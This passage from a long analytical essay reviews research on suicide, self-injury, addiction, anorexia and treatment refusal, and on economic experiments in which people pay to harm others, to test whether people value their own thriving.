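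People who were stopped may already have been hesitating, so Seiden's figure could overstate how often the wish to die passes. Studies of hospital patients cover a much wider group. *Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition of Self-Harm* (Owens, Horrocks and House, 2002) reviewed 90 studies of people who had come to hospital after harming themselves. In the typical study, 2 per cent had died by suicide within a year. In the studies that lasted more than nine years, about 7 per cent had. Carroll, Metcalfe and Gunnell (2014) combined 177 studies and estimated that 1.6 per cent had died by suicide after one year and 3.9 per cent after five.

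These rates are many times higher than in the general population, and a history of self-harm is one of the best-known warning signs of suicide. The rates are also far lower than one would expect if most of these patients had a lasting wish to die, but many of the patients had not meant to die when they harmed themselves, which lowers the average.

Hospital studies have another bias because they start with people who survived an attempt. Bostwick and colleagues (2016), in *Suicide Attempt as a Risk Factor for Completed Suicide*, tried to correct for this by including people who died at their first recorded attempt. Of the 1,490 people they identified in one Minnesota county, 81 died by suicide during the study, 48 of them at that first attempt. A study of survivors would have missed those 48, more than half of the deaths. Nobody can ask them whether they would have changed their minds. They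 may have been more determined than the survivors, or only less lucky.

Henriques and colleagues (2005) studied how 393 people in hospital after a suicide attempt felt about having survived. Roughly a third were glad, about four in ten had mixed feelings, and about a fifth wished they had died. So even very soon after an attempt, only a minority clearly wanted to be dead, but they were about two and a half times as likely as the rest to die by suicide later.

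Many suicidal crises are short. Deisenhammer and colleagues (2009), in *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, interviewed 82 patients after an attempt, and nearly half said they had first thought of suicide no more than ten minutes before the attempt. The patients were recalling a confused time, and some had probably had similar thoughts months or years earlier. But an act that begins and ends within an hour is weak evidence of what a person wants from the rest of their life.

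### What happens when suicide becomes harder

Evidence from England and Wales suggests that many suicidal people do not turn to another means when a common one is removed, as they would if they firmly wanted to die. An industrial change made for commercial reasons gradually removed a common means of suicide there during the 1960s and early 1970s. Annual suicides fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, even though unemployment, which would normally be expected to increase them, rose over the same period (Clarke and Mayhew 1988).

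Sri Lanka's government deliberately restricted a group of dangerous pesticides in the 1990s, and the national suicide rate halved between 1995 and 2005. David Gunnell and colleagues (2007) compared the timing of the fall with trends in unemployment, divorce, alcohol misuse and the civil war, and found that none of these explained it well.

Some people will have switched to another method, but the total fell in both countries, so substitution was far from complete. Restricting a method can only help much where many people would have used it. In Sri Lanka, hospital admissions after self-harm did not fall as deaths did, which suggests that many people still made an attempt but survived. The long-term studies show that most survivors do not go on to die by suicide.

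People at risk of suicide will also help to restrain themselves. Stanley and colleagues (2018) studied a "safety plan", which a patient writes with a clinician at a calmer moment. It lists the person's warning signs, things that have helped before, people to contact, and steps to make their surroundings safer. Among 1,640 patients at American emergency departments, about 3 per cent of those who got a plan and follow-up phone calls showed suicidal behaviour in the next six months, compared with about 5 per cent of those who got the usual care. The study compared different hospitals and didn't assign patients at random, so part of the gap may have another cause. Like the man who drinks and agrees on a sober morning to have the boiler bill taken from his wages, patients who write such a plan expect to want something later that they don't want now, and they take steps in advance to avoid acting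 on it.

### Self-injury without a wish to die

Some people injure themselves without intending to die. Swannell and colleagues (2014) estimated that about 17 per cent of adolescents have done so at least once. To an observer, it looks like the clearest case of a person wanting harm for its own sake.

When researchers ask people why they injure themselves, most describe relief. Taylor and colleagues (2018) combined studies of this question and found that between 63 and 78 per cent of people named managing their emotions, such as getting away from unbearable distress. About a third to a half mentioned reasons involving other people, such as showing how bad they felt. The relief usually doesn't last, and the injury can bring shame and further distress. A person who self-injures for relief is like Heathwood's thirsty man at the polluted river, who gets something he badly needs in a way that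 harms him. Such people would probably accept a safer source of relief if it worked as quickly, and several treatments for self-injury mainly teach other ways to get through distress.

Others say that they are punishing themselves, much like the man who thinks he deserves to be cold. Jill Hooley and Sarah St. Germain (2014), in *Nonsuicidal Self-Injury, Pain, and Self-Criticism*, tested whether this depends on what people think of themselves. People who self-injured were willing to endure more pain in the laboratory than other people were, but they became less willing after a conversation of about five minutes that focused on their own good qualities. Their readiness to suffer therefore seems to depend on a belief about themselves that can change. We cannot tell from the experiment how long the effect would last outside the laboratory, or whether it would occur in someone like Bradley's Jeff,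 whose low opinion of himself is partly correct.

### Wishes to die that do not pass

Some wishes to die are lasting and clear-headed. Since 2002, Dutch law has allowed a doctor to end a patient's life at the patient's request, including when the suffering comes from a psychiatric illness. The doctor must be satisfied that the request is voluntary and well considered, that the suffering is unbearable with no prospect of improvement, and that no reasonable alternative remains. In 2024 the Dutch review committees recorded 9,958 assisted deaths, of which 219 were on psychiatric grounds, up from 138 in 2023. Belgium has a similar law. In February 2024, Canada's parliament voted to delay allowing assisted dying for mental illness alone until March 2027, after several provinces said their health systems were not ready.

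Lieve Thienpont and colleagues (2015) described 100 psychiatric patients in Belgium who had asked for assisted death. Doctors accepted 48 of the requests, and 35 of those patients had an assisted death. Another eight of the 48 postponed or cancelled because knowing that they could die gave them enough peace of mind to go on living. Their wish to die was serious enough to satisfy several doctors, but they may have mainly needed to know that they had the option. The 35 who died, however, had been through a long procedure with many chances to withdraw, and it would be far-fetched to call all of their wishes passing moods.

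Whether suicidal people are counterexamples to the claim that people value their own thriving depends on why they want to die. Someone who wants to die because their life contains almost nothing but suffering, and who would gladly take a cure instead, may value thriving as much as anyone but have lost hope of it. A hedonist could even agree that death is better for them, provided the suffering really will continue.

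Doctors disagree about whether anyone can predict if a patient will recover. Opponents of psychiatric assisted dying argue that nobody can do this reliably, and that hopelessness is itself a symptom of depression. Supporters reply that some patients have already tried every serious treatment over many years, and that doctors accept uncertain forecasts in other illnesses. Both sides assume that the patient would rather be well, but they disagree about whether the patient is right to have stopped expecting to recover.

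### How far the example reaches

Most people with a mental illness do not attempt suicide, and far fewer die by suicide than attempt it. Merete Nordentoft and colleagues (2011) followed Danes for up to 36 years after their first contact with psychiatric services. About 8 per cent of men with bipolar disorder died by suicide, the highest rate in the study. Among women, the rate was highest for those with schizophrenia, at about 5 per cent. Among people with no psychiatric history, it was about 0.7 per cent for men and 0.3 per cent for women.

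Suicide attempts are much more common than deaths. Dong and colleagues (2019) combined surveys of people with major depression and found that about 31 per cent had attempted suicide at some point in their lives. Many of the surveys took place in clinics, where cases are probably more severe. Tailcalled's "quite a few" fairly describes how many mentally ill people act self-destructively, as long as readers don't take it to mean most.

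The example's larger weakness is the motive. Depressed people who choose sad music mostly seem to want calm or something that fits how they feel, and people who self-injure mostly want relief. Most people who survive a suicide attempt do not later die by suicide. The slightly stronger wish for sadness and the belief that one deserves pain come closest to supporting the critic. Both are real, but the wish is weak and the belief may change when people think better of themselves.

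Depression is stronger evidence against the idea that wanting to thrive is enough. In the phone surveys, adults with more symptoms wanted to feel better as often as anyone else but were less successful at it. In England and Wales, many people were saved by a commercial decision that companies made without thinking about them. This doesn't fit the dependence explanation particularly well either, since nobody made the change to keep a workforce or an army healthy. Patients who wrote safety plans had more say in their own protection, but they had to write them before the crisis came, and most had a clinician to help.

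## Anorexia and addiction: changed values or lost control

Depressed people mostly seem to want what other people want, but have more trouble getting it. Anorexia nervosa and addiction look like better cases for the critic, because people can go on harming themselves for years. People with anorexia eat far too little, are intensely afraid of gaining weight and often think they are fat when they are dangerously thin. Some say that being thin matters more than staying alive, and that the illness is part of who they are. Addicted people more often say that they hate wanting the drug. If these accounts are accurate, these people with anorexia harm themselves by pursuing something they value, while the addicted people harm themselves by doing something they don't value.

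### The unwilling addict

Harry Frankfurt drew a distinction in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) that helps to describe addiction. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take heroin or go to bed. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting to stop craving heroin. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving, to understand the patients better, without wanting it to lead to an injection. The doctor would have a second-order desire but no second-order volition in favour of taking the drug.

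Frankfurt's unwilling addict has two conflicting first-order desires, one to take the drug and one to leave it alone, and he wants the second to win. Frankfurt thinks that when this addict takes the drug anyway, he can truthfully say he did it against his will. A willing addict has the same craving but is pleased with it, and would try to revive it if it faded. Both men take the drug every time, so nobody could tell them apart by watching what they choose.

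Gary Watson objected in "Free Agency" (1975) that a second-order desire is only one more desire, and asked why it should represent the person better than any other. A man's wish to be rid of his craving might only reflect brief embarrassment after an argument with his wife. Watson thought the better contrast was between what someone wants and what they judge to be worth having. Both views give the same result for the unwilling addict, since he neither endorses the craving nor places much value on what it gets him.

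### Wanting a drug more without liking it more

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, two neuroscientists at the University of Michigan, proposed in 1993 a way in which people could come to want something like this. Their theory has four steps:

1. The brain has a system, dependent on the chemical dopamine, that makes rewards and the signs of them attractive and hard to ignore. Berridge and Robinson call its effect "wanting". Pleasure, or "liking", depends on largely separate processes.
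2. Addictive drugs stimulate the dopamine system strongly. In some people, repeated doses make it more sensitive, and it can stay that way long after they stop.
3. The stronger reaction becomes attached to things associated with the drug, such as a lighter or a certain street corner, which can then set off a craving.
4. Liking does not grow in the same way, and may shrink as the person gets used to the drug.

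Testing this requires a measure of pleasure that doesn't depend on how hard an animal works for a reward. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. In 1989, Berridge, Robinson and Isabel Venier destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. The rats no longer ate on their own, but they still licked their lips as usual when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths.

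Cindy Wyvell and Berridge (2000) produced the reverse. They taught rats to press a lever for sugar and, in separate sessions, to associate a signal with the arrival of sugar. Then they injected amphetamine, which raises dopamine, into a part of the rats' brains involved in reward. When the signal came on, the rats pressed far more than they did without the drug, although pressing no longer produced sugar. The drug did not increase the pleasure their faces showed when they tasted sugar. A year later, the same researchers found that rats previously given a course of amphetamine also pressed more at the signal, even with none of the drug in their bodies. The earlier doses had left a lasting change, as the theory requires.

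Sugar-seeking in rats is quite different from human addiction, and the human evidence is thinner. Lamb and colleagues (1991) found that a few men with a history of heroin use worked harder at a lever for low doses of morphine than for a placebo, even though they rated the two the same. So people can pursue a drug without noticing any pleasure from it, though this experiment can't show that their wanting had grown over time.

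### Addiction as a choice

The psychologist Gene Heyman argues in *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009) that addicted people keep more control than such experiments suggest. Most eventually stop, often without treatment, and they tend to give ordinary reasons such as money, work or children. Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) estimated from a large American survey that half of people with cocaine dependence recovered within about five years of becoming dependent, compared with about 14 years for alcohol and 26 for nicotine. Lee Robins followed American soldiers who had become addicted to narcotics in Vietnam and found that only about 12 per cent became addicted again within three years of returning home.

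Small rewards can also change what addicted people do. Stephen Higgins and colleagues (1994) gave 40 cocaine-dependent adults the same counselling, but half of them also earned vouchers for goods for each clean urine test. The longest unbroken abstinence averaged 11.7 weeks with vouchers and 6 weeks without. The benefit shrinks after the rewards stop. Ginley and colleagues (2021) combined 23 trials of such schemes and found that people who had received rewards had 22 per cent higher odds of abstinence, typically about six months after the last payment. For smoking, a Cochrane review by Notley and colleagues (2019) found that people offered incentives were about one and a half times as likely to have quit six months or more after starting the programme.

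Heyman thinks addicted people choose one day at a time, without considering the total over many days. In an invented example, a day with the drug is worth 10 to a man who hasn't used it lately, and a day without it is worth 8. Months of constant use lower these values to 4 and 2. The drug is better by 2 on any given day, so he keeps choosing it and ends up with 4 a day when he could have had 8. A voucher worth 3 for a day without the drug is enough to change his choice, because it exceeds the one-day difference of 2.

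The surveys Heyman relies on probably make recovery look easier than it is, since they miss people who have died or are in prison. Hser and colleagues (2001) traced 581 men admitted to a Californian programme for heroin addiction in the early 1960s. Nearly half were dead 33 years later. People in the voucher trials had sought treatment, so the vouchers mostly helped people who already wanted to stop.

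The two accounts are closer than they look, and neither requires a man with an addiction to think that being addicted is good. People can give in to a craving on most evenings even if it isn't irresistible. Jefferson (2024), in *"Terminal Anorexia", Treatment Refusal and Decision-Making Capacity*, rejects the strict test on which people lack control only if they couldn't stop with a gun to their heads, because it is narrower than both the law and common sense. By a more reasonable standard, a man who stops for a voucher but not for his marriage has some control, though less than he needs.

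Some people with addictions probably do see their drug use as valuable. Hanna Pickard, whose view Tarasenko-Struc discusses in *The Thin End of the Wedge*, holds that people with addictions generally use drugs because they see drug use as a valuable part of their identity. If she is right, they would be closer to Frankfurt's willing addict, and their case would start to look like anorexia.

### What patients with anorexia told interviewers

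The British psychiatrist Jacinta Tan, with Tony Hope, Anne Stewart and others, asked patients about this directly. In work published in 2006, they interviewed ten girls and young women with anorexia, aged 13 to 21, and eight sets of parents. They also gave the patients the MacCAT-T, a standard interview for judging whether someone can make a medical decision. It assesses whether patients understand the facts, accept that the facts apply to them, can reason about the options and can express a choice.

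Most did well on the MacCAT-T, but they described a change in what they valued and who they were. One said she hadn't minded dying, and that losing weight was her main goal. Vollmann (2006), in *But I Don't Feel It*, found this striking because in studies of dementia, depression and schizophrenia, the MacCAT-T had instead classed more patients as impaired than other methods did.

Tan, Stewart and colleagues (2010), in *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion*, report a larger set of interviews with 29 young women aged 15 to 26 (median 17) who had anorexia or had recently had it. All the women thought doctors should override a refusal of treatment if that was necessary to save the patient's life. Only two had been under a formal order, but 15 described some loss of choice, often because staff had threatened an order or parents had insisted. Many had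 fought treatment at the time and were grateful later. One said that when she was ill she would have carried on losing weight until she died, and that she now hated to think people might have left her alone just because she said no.

Beyond that, they mostly did not support compulsion. Two thought it could be useful early in the illness, but they generally believed that nobody recovers without some cooperation. They minded being belittled or ignored more than being restricted. Two had accepted treatment only because their parents were so distressed.

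Other patients say openly that they want the illness. In *A desire for anorexia*, Lavis quotes a woman called Nita, who felt that she and the illness had grown together and asked, "without it, what would I be?" Another woman said that with anorexia she wasn't alone. Psychiatrists call a condition "egosyntonic" when patients endorse its symptoms and see them as fitting their own goals, and anorexia is a standard example.

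### Whether an illness can disqualify a value

Tan and colleagues called such priorities "pathological values". They argued in 2006 that a value that clearly comes from a mental disorder isn't authentically the person's, and that a treatment decision based on it is suspect. Their test was to compare what a patient cares about at the height of the illness with what she cared about before. They didn't want doctors to reject values merely for being strange.

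The proposal would explain why doctors may feed a starving patient against her will but may not give blood to a Jehovah's Witness who refuses it. Tarasenko-Struc doubts the proposal. Obsessive-compulsive disorder may lead someone to value cleanliness, but they may still be fit to make all their own decisions. Tarasenko-Struc also invents a patient, E, who is 34 and has admired thin women, especially her mother, since adolescence. Thinness gradually took the place of tennis, travel and most of her friends. When her doctor warns her that she could die within a year, she says she is willing to take the risk and can't imagine her life without anorexia. Since she valued thinness before she fell ill, comparing her values then and now gives no reason to call her present ones alien.

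Critics also say the argument is circular. Elwyn (2023), in *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa*, describes the complaint that assessors sometimes presume patients can't decide because they have anorexia, without engaging with the reasons they give. *The ability to value* (2024) argues that clinicians should not decide which values are correct. Jefferson adds that the line between a patient and her illness may be one that patients and clinicians draw together, and that it would be more honest to say that doctors are overriding her for her own good.

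A value's origin alone doesn't seem enough to disqualify it. Many people become more religious after a heart attack or more careful after a breakdown, and keep the change. Whether the value lasts once the person is well seems more relevant, and here the interviews give Tan's side some support. Jefferson notes that some psychological symptoms improve as patients regain weight. If a value depends on starvation, the patient is unlikely to keep it under better conditions.

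Gratitude afterwards is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because any treatment that changed people's values would tend to leave them glad of the change, including treatments nobody would defend. The interviews also couldn't include patients who had died, and nearly all the women interviewed had had some treatment. Tarasenko-Struc points out that such people were always likely to have mixed feelings about food, so their answers may not hold for someone like E.

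Evans accepts in *Medical Paternalism, Anorexia Nervosa, and the Problem of Pathological Values* that building treatment around what patients value can avoid the problem in milder conflicts. An artist with bipolar disorder stopped taking lithium because it dulled her experience of colour, and she and her psychiatrist agreed that she would take a different drug for short periods when a friend noticed the warning signs. But she and her psychiatrist both wanted her symptoms under control. If a patient really puts thinness first, the clinician can discuss her values in the hope of changing them, which is still paternalism, or discuss them without that hope and risk helping her to starve. Evans thinks it is wishful to expect that enough good conversation will change her values, particularly when she has been ill for a long time.

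### How clinicians and courts treat refusal

Clinicians are divided. In a 2008 British survey, *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*, 72 per cent agreed that refusing treatment reflects the influence of the illness and not fully the patient's true wishes. Sixty-nine per cent said that mildly ill patients were choosing their behaviour, and 59 per cent said that severely ill patients were not. *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa* (Takimoto, 2022) found that only 23 per cent of doctors in Japan, 32 per cent in Britain and 35 per cent in the United States thought such patients unable to make appropriate decisions. In 2016, Elzakkers and colleagues assessed 70 women with anorexia and judged 24 to have impaired capacity. So roughly two-thirds could decide by the usual standards, including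 some who might refuse food.

English judges have mostly said that fear prevents a patient from weighing the choice at all, and have avoided saying that she has the wrong values. *Anorexia, Capacity, and Best Interests* describes a case in which the judge found that a woman's compulsion to keep calories out had become "the card that trumps all others". On this reasoning, her refusal is a loss of control. A finding of incapacity doesn't always lead to forced treatment, however. Jefferson describes a case in which the court decided that a 19-year-old lacked capacity but should still be allowed to stop treatment and go home, because the treatment was unlikely to succeed.

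The case of a woman known as Patricia shows how unsettled the practice is. In 2023 a judge in the Court of Protection, which makes decisions for adults who can't make their own, ruled that doctors should not tube-feed her by force. CASCAIDr's *Z NHS Foundation Trust Y NHS Foundation Trust v Patricia* (2023) recounts that a doctor had told the court she had "a partner", meaning anorexia, which was controlling part of her mind. By 2025 she was close to death but said she wanted to live. Her parents and aunt asked the court to lift the ruling, and a second judge agreed, saying that the autonomy it gave her had laid "an impossible burden" on her.

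Patricia, now 26, has been detained in a specialist unit since September 2025. On 1 July 2026 the unit switched to feeding her entirely by tube, under restraint and sedation. She went back to court, saying she was still willing to eat and drink and wanted a different plan. Peel (2026), in *Re Patricia (MHA 1983 and s28 MCA 2005)*, dismissed her application without deciding whether the feeding was good for her. The Mental Health Act lets the clinician in charge treat a detained patient's mental disorder without her consent, even if she is capable of giving it, and the Court of Protection has no power to interfere. Patricia can still seek judicial review or bring a human rights claim.

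English law makes the argument over pathological values largely unnecessary for detained patients. Patricia also isn't much like E. She says she wants to live and will accept food, though her doctors don't think she can eat enough without force.

### Why anorexia is the harder case

Addiction mostly fits the loss-of-control reading, as with the man who means to pay for the boiler but spends the money on drink. If Heyman is right, addiction is also partly a miscalculation, because people choose each day without considering how that choice affects the following days. Either way, a typical addicted person who seeks help can value thriving as much as anyone, and vouchers help him do what he already wanted to do.

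Some patients with anorexia hold mistaken beliefs about the size of their own bodies, and many have also lost control. Tarasenko-Struc cites interviews by Godier and Park (2015) in which more than two-thirds of patients felt they had less control over restricting their food. Hope and colleagues, in *Agency, ambivalence and authenticity* (2013), argue that anxiety can drive a refusal while the patient gives quite different reasons for it. A patient who says she prefers death to gaining weight may therefore be trying to explain a fear she doesn't understand.

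What remains in someone like E is closest to a sacrifice for something she values more, rather than a wish for harm, since refusing food usually doesn't express a wish to die. If she could be both thin and healthy, she might well accept. But Jennifer Radden, whom Evans quotes, says patients also commonly express the view that self-starvation is itself an achievement. A patient who holds this view would get little from effortless thinness, because the deprivation is part of what she values. Like the guilty man who wants to suffer, she can't have the supposed good without the harm.

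This is why anorexia is a harder case than addiction for the view that people value their own thriving. The unwilling addict already wants, on reflection, to protect his health, whereas E does not, and asking her which desire she would like to act on only confirms her refusal. A defender could say that thinness is what makes E's life go well, as the simplest desire theory implies, but then people who value their own thriving may starve to death in pursuit of it. A more attractive reply is that E would want something else if she were properly nourished and thinking clearly. This is probably true of many patients, though someone may have to feed them against their will before they can find out. Tarasenko-Struc concedes that nobody knows how many patients embrace the illness as fully as E does.

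## Experiments in which people pay to harm others

The patient E starves mainly herself, but the critic's other example, a nation bent on revenge, concerns people who want someone else to do badly. It counts against the broader claim that people value human thriving in general. Since the late 1990s, economists have measured the wish to see others do badly by giving people money and a chance to destroy somebody else's. In a game, an experimenter can remove motives such as fear or grievance one at a time and see how much destruction is left, which is impossible in a war. Offering the man upstairs a repair for his own flat alone would show what he wanted in a similar way.

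### Paying to destroy other people's winnings

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, had groups of four people place bets for ten rounds at screened-off computers. The two players whose surnames came first in the alphabet got a larger stake in every round and then a gift worth £3. They ended with about £11 each on average, and the other two with about £6. All four could then pay to destroy part of any other player's winnings. Destroying a pound cost between 2 and 25 pence, depending on the session, and nobody received the destroyed money.

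Of the 116 people who played at Warwick University, 62.5 per cent paid to destroy other players' earnings, and the average player lost nearly half of their earnings this way. When the price was 25 pence, people destroyed less than at lower prices, but they were about as likely to destroy something and spent almost 15 per cent of their own earnings on it. Zizzo and Oswald had expected that price to stop most of the destruction. The proportion of people who destroyed earnings hardly changed when the researchers left out players who seemed confused, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result.

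Much of this looks like a protest about fairness. The players without gifts targeted undeserved money much more than money won by betting. The players with gifts behaved differently, apparently because they expected to be attacked. One of them, who also had the highest winnings, explained afterwards, "So I fried them first."

In a later experiment, reported in *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo removed the reason for striking first by carrying out the choices of only one player, picked at random after everyone had decided. A player whose choices counted could lose nothing to the others. Almost half still paid to destroy money, but they destroyed only about 23 per cent of other people's earnings. The two experiments differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but fear seems to account for part of the destruction.

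### Destruction without a grievance

*The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (Abbink and Sadrieh, 2008) gave both players in a pair the same expected pay to remove unfairness as a motive. Forty students at Tilburg University earned money by rating magazine advertisements, and after each round they could destroy up to 80 cents of their partner's earnings, at no cost or gain to themselves. In the open version of the game, the partner could see exactly what the other player had done. In the hidden version, chance also destroyed a random amount, so the partner usually couldn't tell what had caused the loss.

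Students destroyed money in 8.5 per cent of decisions in the open version and 39.4 per cent in the hidden one. Those who had earned little in a round did not destroy noticeably more than the others, so envy is a poor explanation. Abbink and Sadrieh attributed the destruction to a pleasure in being nasty, but acknowledged that some students may have destroyed their partner's money because they expected their partner to destroy theirs.

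One way to check is to let only one of the two players do harm. Jeon and Mago (2026) review several experiments of this kind in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*. Klaus Abbink and Thomas de Haan (2014) had pairs build up earnings over several rounds, during which a player could pay to wipe out the other's earnings and leave them unable to strike back. The rate of destruction was 77.8 per cent when both players could do this and zero when only one could. Simunovic and colleagues (2013) found that about half of their players struck first when both were able to, compared with 4 per cent when only one was. Most of those who had struck first chose to defend themselves instead when they were given a means of defence.

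In other one-sided games, Kessler and colleagues (2012) found that 15.5 per cent of players destroyed money when they had nothing to fear, and Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) found that about 11 per cent did so in a game where it was free. So between none and about one in six people will harm a stranger without fear, envy or gain, depending on the game. Most of the others who destroy money are more like the man with the electric heaters than the man with the grudge, because they would stop if they knew that the other player meant no harm.

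### Boredom, small stakes and being watched

*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025), the largest survey of such games, combines 95 studies with a total of 24,086 participants. On average, people destroyed something on about 30 per cent of the occasions when they could, and they were more destructive in field experiments than in laboratories. The researchers found no sign that journals prefer to publish results showing more destruction. Rates varied widely around the average, and the researchers advise paying more attention to the separate types of game.

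One objection is that people given only one button will press it out of boredom. Abbink and Sadrieh tried to prevent this by attaching the choice to a long and tedious task, and they still found a lot of destruction. However, Jeon and Mago report that Müller and colleagues (2022) reduced destruction considerably by giving players something else to do. It fell almost to zero when the same researchers described the money as the group's common property. Blackwell and Diamond (2017) eliminated it by asking players to hug before the game, whereas 22 per cent of players who had not hugged destroyed money. This suggests that the players' wish to harm each other was not very strong.

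People also behave better when others are watching. Vorlaufer (2019) ran a game with 480 people in rural Namibia, and 29.8 per cent destroyed money when the experimenter, but not the other player, could find out who they were. The share was 15.8 per cent when players had to tell the experimenter their decision in person. It was 19.4 per cent under complete anonymity, so more anonymity doesn't always lead more people to destroy money.

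The sums in these games are small, so participants can harm others for only a few pounds. Masclet and Rebière (2023) compared real with imaginary money and found that real money reduced the amount destroyed only slightly. This is some evidence that the small stakes don't explain the results, but we can't infer much from it about what people would do if revenge cost them their house. Larger stakes could make people more or less willing to harm someone, since doing so would cost more but would also be more satisfying to a person who hates them.

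People in greater need also seem more willing to pay to harm others. Prediger and colleagues (2014) compared Namibian herders who had similar customs but grazing land of different quality. Forty per cent of those on poor land paid to reduce a stranger's income, against 23 per cent of those on better land. Herders on poor land were also more likely than the others to pay when they did not expect the other player to harm them (22 per cent against 7 per cent).

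### Punishment, and revenge for punishment

Most people in these games had not been wronged by the other player, so they showed spite rather than a vindictive preference. To study revenge, economists usually give players something to avenge by having them play a public goods game. Four people get 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including those who put in nothing.

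If all four contribute everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each player ends up with 32. If nobody contributes, they all keep their 20. Each token contributed returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the contributor, so a selfish player contributes nothing and hopes the others will. In a version with punishment, players then see what everyone contributed and can pay to reduce one another's earnings. Each token they spend takes three from the person they choose.

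In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002) had students in Zurich play this game with new partners every round, so nobody who punished a free rider could gain if that person contributed more later. The students punished free riders anyway. In the last round with punishment, about three-quarters of the students contributed at least 15 of their 20 tokens, while in the last round without it, about three-quarters contributed 5 or fewer. People's willingness to pay to harm others can therefore leave strangers better off.

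Revenge can undo the benefit. Suppose three players contribute all their tokens and the fourth contributes none. Each of the three spends 3 tokens on punishing the fourth, who loses 27. The fourth then gets a turn to retaliate and spends 1 token on punishing each of them.

| Stage | Each contributor | The free rider |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 |
| After the project pays out | 24 | 44 |
| After punishment | 21 | 17 |
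| After revenge | 18 | 14 |

All four now have less than they started with, and together they have 68 tokens instead of the 128 that full cooperation would have given them. The contributors were still slightly ahead after punishing the free rider, but three tokens' worth of revenge was enough to put them behind.

In the experiment that made such revenge well known, players had to wait until the next round to retaliate, and they did not know who had punished them, though high contributors were the obvious suspects. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran this version with 1,120 people, mostly students, in 16 cities. Players in some cities punished almost nobody except low contributors, while players in others punished high contributors just as much. *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* contrasts Boston,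 Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich with Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens, and notes that the people who punished generous players were profiting from that generosity.

The effect on cooperation was large. When players could punish each other, they contributed about 18 of their 20 tokens on average in Boston and fewer than 6 in Athens. Herrmann and colleagues found more punishment of contributors in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of things like tax evasion. They concluded that punishment helps only groups that already have strong norms of cooperation. One group of students per city is weak evidence about a whole country. Some of the players who punished contributors may also have disliked looking bad next to generous people, rather than wanting revenge.

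People do far more harm in a game designed around feuds. In the vendetta game, which Bolle, Tan and Zizzo introduced in 2014, two players take turns and can each pay to take away part of what the other has, until both stop or nothing is left to take. Karakostas and colleagues found that players attacked in 60 per cent of decisions in such games, compared with 14 per cent in public goods games and similar dilemmas where people could hit back after being punished. The researchers suggest that people think of cooperating when a game involves a common project and of feuding when they play a vendetta game.

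### Why a readiness for revenge might pay

The economist Robert Frank defends vindictiveness in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) with the example of a man who owns a 200-dollar briefcase. A thief knows that going to court over it would cost the owner 300 dollars in lost earnings. The thief can safely take the briefcase if the owner is known to care only about money, but will probably leave it alone if he is known to get furious and go to court whatever it costs. The furious owner therefore keeps his briefcase and, with luck, never has to go to court.

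The same figures show how well the threat has to work. An owner who never retaliates loses 200 dollars per theft, while one who always retaliates loses 500 (assuming the briefcase is gone for good). Over ten thefts, the owner who never retaliates loses 2,000 dollars. If a reputation for revenge would reduce those ten thefts to three, the owner who always retaliates loses only 1,500 dollars, but if it reduced them only to five, he would lose 2,500. In general, if *v* is the loss from an attack and *c* is the cost of revenge, a vindictive disposition reduces a person's total loss only if it cuts the number of attacks to less than *v*/(*v* + *c*) of what it would otherwise be, which is 40 per cent in this example.

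Each act of revenge in this example makes the owner 300 dollars poorer, even if being disposed to take revenge saves him money over his life. He can't keep the savings and skip the revenge, because a thief who expected him to weigh the cost at the last moment wouldn't fear him. Frank thinks anger helps because it is hard to fake and makes people carry out threats they would drop if they thought only about money.

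Some of the laboratory evidence fits this. In Abbink and Sadrieh's open game, victims retaliated at once and destruction soon died away, but it rose sharply in the final round, when nobody could retaliate. Fear of retaliation only partly explains why people behaved better in the open. In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, Abbink and Herrmann (2009) had people play a similar game only once, which ruled out later revenge. According to Jeon and Mago, 10 per cent destroyed money when the victim would know they had done it, against 25.8 per cent when chance might have been responsible. Some people seem to be ashamed to destroy money openly even when they cannot be punished for it.

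Deterrence also works only if the potential attacker can see the threat before attacking and correctly tell who did what. It fails if the first blow leaves the victim unable to retaliate, as in Abbink and de Haan's game, where a nervous player does best to strike early. It also fails between two vindictive people when one accidentally does something that looks like an insult. Their vindictiveness may have served them both well against thieves, but it can then keep a feud going that neither would have chosen.

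Punishing others may not benefit the punisher, even where it helps the group. In *Winners Don't Punish*, Anna Dreber and colleagues (2008) had pairs play a repeated game in which they could cooperate, defect or pay to punish, and the highest earners punished least. Whether punishment benefits a group depends partly on how long the game lasts. Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) found that punishment raised earnings in a public goods game of 50 rounds, where the threat alone eventually kept people contributing, but not in one of 10 rounds.

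Frank may well have explained why people are vindictive, but explaining the wish to harm others doesn't make it any less real, just as explaining hunger doesn't. Someone whose anger evolved to deter thieves can want an enemy to suffer even when this would deter nobody.

### Whether groups are nastier than individuals

Revenge is one reason people give for supporting wars, and they usually support them as members of a large group. A single vote rarely decides the outcome, and in a secret ballot nobody can trace the result to one voter. In *Nastiness in Groups*, Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues (2024) tested whether sharing responsibility in this way makes people more willing to do harm. They gave 795 university students in eastern Slovakia €10 each and asked whether they would pay 50 cents to destroy €5 belonging to an anonymous student.

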